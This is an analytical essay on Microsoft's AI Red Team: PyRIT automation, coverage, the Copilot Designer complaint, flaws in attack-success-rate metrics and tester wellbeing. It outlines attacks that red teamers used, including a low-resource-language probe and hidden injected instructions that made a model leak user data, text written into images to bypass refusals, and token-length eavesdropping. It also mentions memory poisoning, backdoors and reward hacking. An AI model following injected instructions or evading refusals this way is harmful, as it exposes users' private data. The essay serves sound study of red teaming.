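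Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes the bug bar as setting severity levels for content as well, but the published version contradicts this. Perhaps staff use a fuller version internally. Outside researchers have only the published one. They also have less reason to look for content problems, because Microsoft excludes these from its AI bug bounty, which pays for reports of flaws. Researchers can still report content problems under the label "AI derived harm".

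Siva Kumar admitted in SC Media that the industry handles traditional security failures better than psychosocial harms, meaning harms to a user's mental health, relationships or wellbeing, because it has had longer to learn how. The bug bar reflects this, since some psychosocial harms may not fit its categories. Its self-harm category covers content that promotes or encourages dangerous behaviour, but a chatbot that responds coldly to a bereaved user, or makes a lonely one dependent on it, may do neither.

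### What PyRIT automates

Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, as open-source software on 22 February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). A tester starts with an objective, such as getting a chatbot to produce hateful content. PyRIT can supply prompts from a dataset, generate variations and convert them into other forms, then send them to the system under test. It can also carry on a conversation over several turns, using another model to generate the attacker's messages. A scoring program rates the replies as true or false or on a scale, and PyRIT stores the conversations and scores for later analysis.

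Later versions package these steps into ready-made tests. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* lists red-team scenarios that a tester can run with a single command, including ones for content harms, psychosocial harms, scams and leaks. *PyRIT* describes a graphical interface, CoPyRIT, for people who want to hold the conversations themselves.

*PyRIT*, a paper from October 2024, reports that more than 100 red-team operations had used the tool. This is hard to reconcile with the count by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which was just over 80 operations in total as of that month, covering more than 100 products. The PyRIT figure may be a count of products. Either way, the team clearly used the tool a lot, and Bullwinkel and colleagues credit it with a major shift away from fully manual testing.

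Automation makes thousands of attempts practical, but the replies still have to be judged for harm. PyRIT can use a language model to do this. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this works well for simple tasks such as detecting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. A model, like most testers, could judge a reply about drug doses to be sensible when it is dangerous, so the team has brought in subject experts for several operations. Microsoft researchers have also questioned the validity of common red-team metrics.

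Thigpen (2025), a Microsoft product manager, recommends using automated tools to find potential risks and human experts to analyse them. This is sensible, but experts who see only the replies a program has flagged will miss the ones it wrongly passed. Those errors are most likely in the specialised subjects where the experts are needed, so experts should also read a sample of the replies that passed.

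### Languages, outside experts and the strain on testers

The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 language models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Microsoft had done the later stage of training, which includes teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, only in English. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over to the other languages surprisingly well. But all four languages have plenty of written material for a model to learn from, and the result may not hold for languages with much less. Testers also can't rely on translation alone. They need to know the place as well as the language, because a remark that is harmless in one country can be inflammatory in another.

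Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media in April 2025 that team members were fluent in 17 languages and that 95% of them spoke more than one. Those 17 leave out most of the languages that Microsoft's customers speak. In July 2026 the company acknowledged that no single internal team could fully supply the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge the work required.

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced an External Red Team Alliance in response. The company has funded 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on what they study, and is building a network of specialists who can join its tests directly. The network will do more for the team's own coverage, since the labs are free to work on something else. Over the previous year, Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms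 and government institutes that specialise in dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

Some judgments depend on the testers' own reactions. Bullwinkel and colleagues list "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" as a question only a person can answer. Testers read far more disturbing material than most users ever will, and they need to be able to stop when it becomes too much and to get mental health support.

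## How the wider remit has worked out: workload, measurement and criticism (2023 to 2026)

The AI Red Team now runs far more operations than it did when it began testing for harmful output. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the team ran 67 operations in 2024, and Microsoft counted more than 100 in 2025. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the total from 2021 to October 2024 at over 80. If the team spread its 2024 operations evenly over the year, it had finished about 55 of them by that October. That leaves only 25 or 30 for the previous three years, or roughly one every six weeks, compared with about two a week in 2025.

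Even so, the team sees only a small part of what Microsoft releases. It has covered about five products for every four operations, so 100 operations would reach around 125 products, while Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. Many of these were probably minor, and the central team takes the cases the company considers riskiest. In 2024 it tested every flagship model that joined the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells OpenAI's models to business customers, and every new model in Microsoft's own Phi series. But Microsoft also handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses submissions in the year to June 2026, so most of the projects singled out under its own rules can't have gone through the AI Red Team. For most releases, then, the team that built the product does the red teaming, using tools from the experts.

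### Did harm testing displace security testing?

Bullwinkel and colleagues sort the products they tested into models, which customers reach through a cloud service, and systems, which build a model into a copilot, a plugin or another application. The distinction affects which harms testers can find. A model can write something hateful on its own, but it can leak a user's email only as part of a system with access to the mailbox, such as a copilot.

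A growing share of operations look for harmful content, but the total number of operations grew so fast that security testing could still have increased. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe plenty of security work. In one operation, testers wrote instructions in a language that the model had seen little of in training, and used them to discover the names of the application's internal functions. They then hid instructions in material that the model would read, which made it write a script calling those functions. Running the script gave the testers users' private data.

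The team also warns against overlooking flaws that don't involve the model. It cites outside researchers who found that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Safety training could not have fixed this, because the encryption hid the words but not the length of each piece of text as it was sent, and an eavesdropper could guess the words from those lengths.

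Some operations need both security and responsible AI skills. The team tested whether a model that takes images and text together would help with illegal activities. The model usually refused when testers typed the request, but often complied when they wrote the same instructions across the image. The harm was a matter for responsible AI specialists, while looking for another way in is routine for security testers. This example is a better argument for a joint team than anything in Microsoft's accounts of how the two groups came together. But some tests don't require security skills, such as checking whether an image generator draws every secretary as a woman.

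Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software, have since added to the team's security work. About 30% of the generative AI releases that Microsoft reviewed in the year to June 2026 involved them. The red team has been studying memory poisoning, in which someone manipulates a system into remembering false information, and ways to detect backdoors in models that anyone can download. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise engineers to assume that a language model given untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information in its input. Unlike a chatbot, an agent may also send that output to someone. The published yearly split between harm and security testing ends in 2024, so the balance may have moved back towards security.

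### More kinds of harm, and help from outside

The team's work on harms also kept growing. In 2024 it tested models that turn text into video or sound, and added recordings of singing and a wider range of emotional expression to its collection of jailbreak attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues listed persuasion, deception and self-replication among the abilities that red teams still needed to learn how to test. In early 2026 Microsoft updated its Frontier Governance Framework, its rules for the most capable models, to clarify how it tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control.

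Psychosocial harms have become harder to treat as secondary. People use Copilot on their phones for health questions more than for anything else, and nearly one in five health conversations involves users assessing their own symptoms. Microsoft says it has put more emphasis on measuring psychosocial harms, but the field has no agreed way to measure them. A task force at MLCommons, an industry body that makes AI benchmarks, is still discussing how to define them.

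By July 2026 the team's list also included alignment failures, in which a system pursues something other than what people wanted from it. The team's 2019 taxonomy of failures had already included similar problems, such as reward hacking and harmful side effects, but at that time they mostly affected research systems. Now an agent with access to a company's files can fail in the same ways.

Siva Kumar announced the External Red Team Alliance, with 18 university labs, on 27 July 2026. In doing so he admitted that one internal team lacks the necessary range, and the admission carries more weight because he founded that team. Microsoft called outside expertise "essential" in many cases.

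Siva Kumar justified the alliance partly by the need for other languages and regional knowledge, but both research areas he described concern cybersecurity: how people can attack or abuse AI systems, and how AI can help defenders. Some labs may well address that need anyway, since Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who endorsed the alliance, stressed risks in places with few resources. Microsoft can't require this because its gifts are unrestricted. The lack of restrictions is probably still worthwhile because it lets the labs publish awkward results without asking permission, although a lab hoping for a second gift may still hesitate to publish them.

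### The Copilot Designer complaint

One of the clearest public warnings about harm to ordinary users came from Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft. On 6 March 2024, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, after trying for three months to get somebody to deal with it (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). When he typed only "car accident", the tool tended to add a sexually objectified woman to some of the pictures. He also listed violence, political bias and underage drinking among its outputs.

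The car accident pictures appeared without any provocation from the user, which Bullwinkel and colleagues consider probably worse than a successful jailbreak. Finding them also took no ingenuity, since a tester could type the same two words fifty times and look at the results.

Jones does not seem to have been a member of the AI Red Team. WHDH, a Boston television station, reported that he told the board he worked on red teaming, but Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* describes him as testing the tool in his free time. His complaint is therefore not direct evidence of whether the team had tested Copilot Designer or what it had found.

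Microsoft replied that it appreciated Jones's effort and had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels". By his account, he had already tried several ways of raising his concerns. The company first sent him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model the tool relied on. When he posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it. He also urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, but it "refused that recommendation", according to the letter quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

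Jones agreed that the core problem was in OpenAI's model. But he told O'Brien that ChatGPT used the same model without producing the same harmful images, because OpenAI had used different safeguards. If he was right, Microsoft needed to fix its own safeguards, and OpenAI had already shown that this was possible. A news story reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project says Microsoft's tool appeared to be filtering its output heavily after Jones went public. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that stronger filters were not hard to add.

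The complaint also casts doubt on Microsoft's claim that none of its AI incidents in 2024 resulted from a malfunction or from benign use, and that every one involved people trying to misuse its products. Jones was complaining early that year about ordinary prompts, so Microsoft presumably didn't class the problem as an incident. An incident process that grew out of computer security may be much better at detecting attacks than at detecting cases where an ordinary user sees something vile but doesn't report it. In its 2026 report, by contrast, Microsoft attributed 13% of the reported issues it could act on to "AI-Derived Harm", compared with 21.3% for information disclosure and 5% for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own program on someone else's machine. The company warns that the data are noisy. It has also revised its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

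### What an attack success rate measures

At Microsoft, a measurement team separate from the red team estimates how common a harm is. The company's 2026 report mentions that the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, a group at Microsoft Research, had found "significant validity gaps" in commonly used red-team metrics. The paper behind that remark, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), criticizes the attack success rate, usually understood as the fraction of attacks that work.

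Researchers use these rates to rank systems by safety and attacks by strength. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is meaningful only if both rates accurately estimate the same kind of thing. Published studies often compare rates that estimate different things. In one study, a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an established one 31% on the same model. But the new method got 392 tries at each harmful request and counted as successful if any reply was harmful, while the older one got a single try. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

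To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to a version of Meta's Llama 2. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge. This fits the red team's experience that simple methods often do as well as elaborate ones, and it suggests that much of the apparent success of some elaborate methods comes from repeated attempts.

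Accuracy fails in two ways. First, the "harmful" requests may be harmless. The same set of 160 prompts included one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier study had used the set's ten prompts about political activities to argue that GPT-4 was breaking OpenAI's policy, but only one of them clearly called for a violation.

The second concerns the judge, often another language model, that decides whether each reply is harmful. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate of harmful replies, $t$ the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The rate it reports will on average be

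$$t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose two chatbots each give harmful replies half the time. On the first, the judge catches 76% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so it reports that 46% of replies are harmful. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, and the chatbots are equally harmful, but the first looks safer. Other researchers found this kind of uneven error in practice, when two judges often mistook a safe habit of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely made that error with other models.

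Chouldechova and colleagues took their examples from published studies of jailbreaks, not from the AI Red Team's operations. They also exempt red teaming that aims only to prove that a failure is possible, which describes most of the team's published work. Their criticism applies more directly to the next step, in which Microsoft calculates rates to decide whether a product needs more work. As with Bing Chat, staff compare the automated labels with people's. That is the right check, but Chouldechova and colleagues recommend doing it separately for each system, because a new version of a chatbot could otherwise seem safer merely because its style led the automated judge to mislabel its responses.

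### "Security theater"

The best-known academic criticism is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which compared six red-teaming exercises, including Microsoft's work on Bing Chat. It found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it or what anyone must disclose. Testers with little time tended to keep attacking where harmful output came easily and left harder areas untested. The paper concluded that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk "verge[s] on security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures people.

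Their criticism is of what companies claim. They could judge only what was public, and they accept that the same companies may be testing effectively in private. Very little was public about Bing Chat. Developers had released specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and Bing Chat was not one of them. Anthropic, by contrast, had published 38,961 attacks on an early model.

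Microsoft improved on this in January 2025, when Bullwinkel and colleagues published five cases. The cases still omit some of the information that Feffer and colleagues want every red team to provide, such as how much risk would have been acceptable and how much time the work took. Secrecy makes sense for an attack that still works, but security researchers normally publish once the fault is fixed. There is even less reason to withhold statistics on stereotypes, because attackers can't use them to break into a system.

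The five cases also bear on the objection that the team finds problems and leaves others to fix them. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) wrote that it was unclear how many of the issues red teams find ever get fixed. All four work at Microsoft Research, though they used no internal information. Bullwinkel and colleagues report a repair only in the case of the outdated video component. They don't say what happened after the other four, which concern harmful output. Microsoft does have a process for repairs. For its Phi-3 models, it alternated rounds of testing and fixing until they withstood a wide range of attacks. But fixing a chatbot that mishandles grief has no end point as obvious as the patch for a security flaw.

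*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, a 2025 critique, argues that the field remains "narrowly focused on technical vulnerabilities" in models. This is only partly fair to Microsoft's team, which tests whole products and has rejected the idea that engineering alone can make AI safe. It is a fairer criticism of relying on such a team, since no test of GPT-4 would have revealed that Microsoft was apparently letting people in India use it before the joint safety board had agreed.

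### Whose judgement, and at what cost

Gillespie and colleagues compare red teaming with the early years of content moderation on social media, when employees followed a rule of "Feel bad? Take it down". Engineers noticed harms obvious to people like themselves and underestimated those that women and minorities faced. The comparison is awkward for Microsoft because its red team also asks whether a reply makes the tester uncomfortable. The team's written guidelines on distressed users matter because a tester's discomfort is a good reason to examine a reply more closely but doesn't reliably show whether it is harmful.

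Gillespie and colleagues also describe how the work can harm red teamers. Unlike moderators, who review material made by others, red teamers have to think it up themselves. They may spend the day playing a racist or a sex trafficker, working out what such a person would ask for and then reading the answers. One red teamer suggested the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Gillespie and colleagues warn of moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own conscience even for a good purpose, in addition to the trauma that moderators have reported.

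There is little direct research on red teamers. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal for an academic workshop, called for studies of who does this work and under what conditions. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their team draws on and contributes to wellbeing research. They thank Jina Suh, who co-wrote the essay with Gillespie, for comments on their paper, but they don't say how many testers use the support on offer. Usage figures would be hard to interpret because people avoid therapists for reasons that include stigma and fear for their jobs. Gillespie and colleagues think contact with others who do the same work may help more, though confidentiality agreements can stop testers from discussing their work.

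Automation would spare people some of this material, but Gillespie and colleagues expect it to make the remaining testers less visible and to draw money away from their care. Their work may also get worse, because software can sort the routine insults, leaving people with the replies that are hardest to judge.
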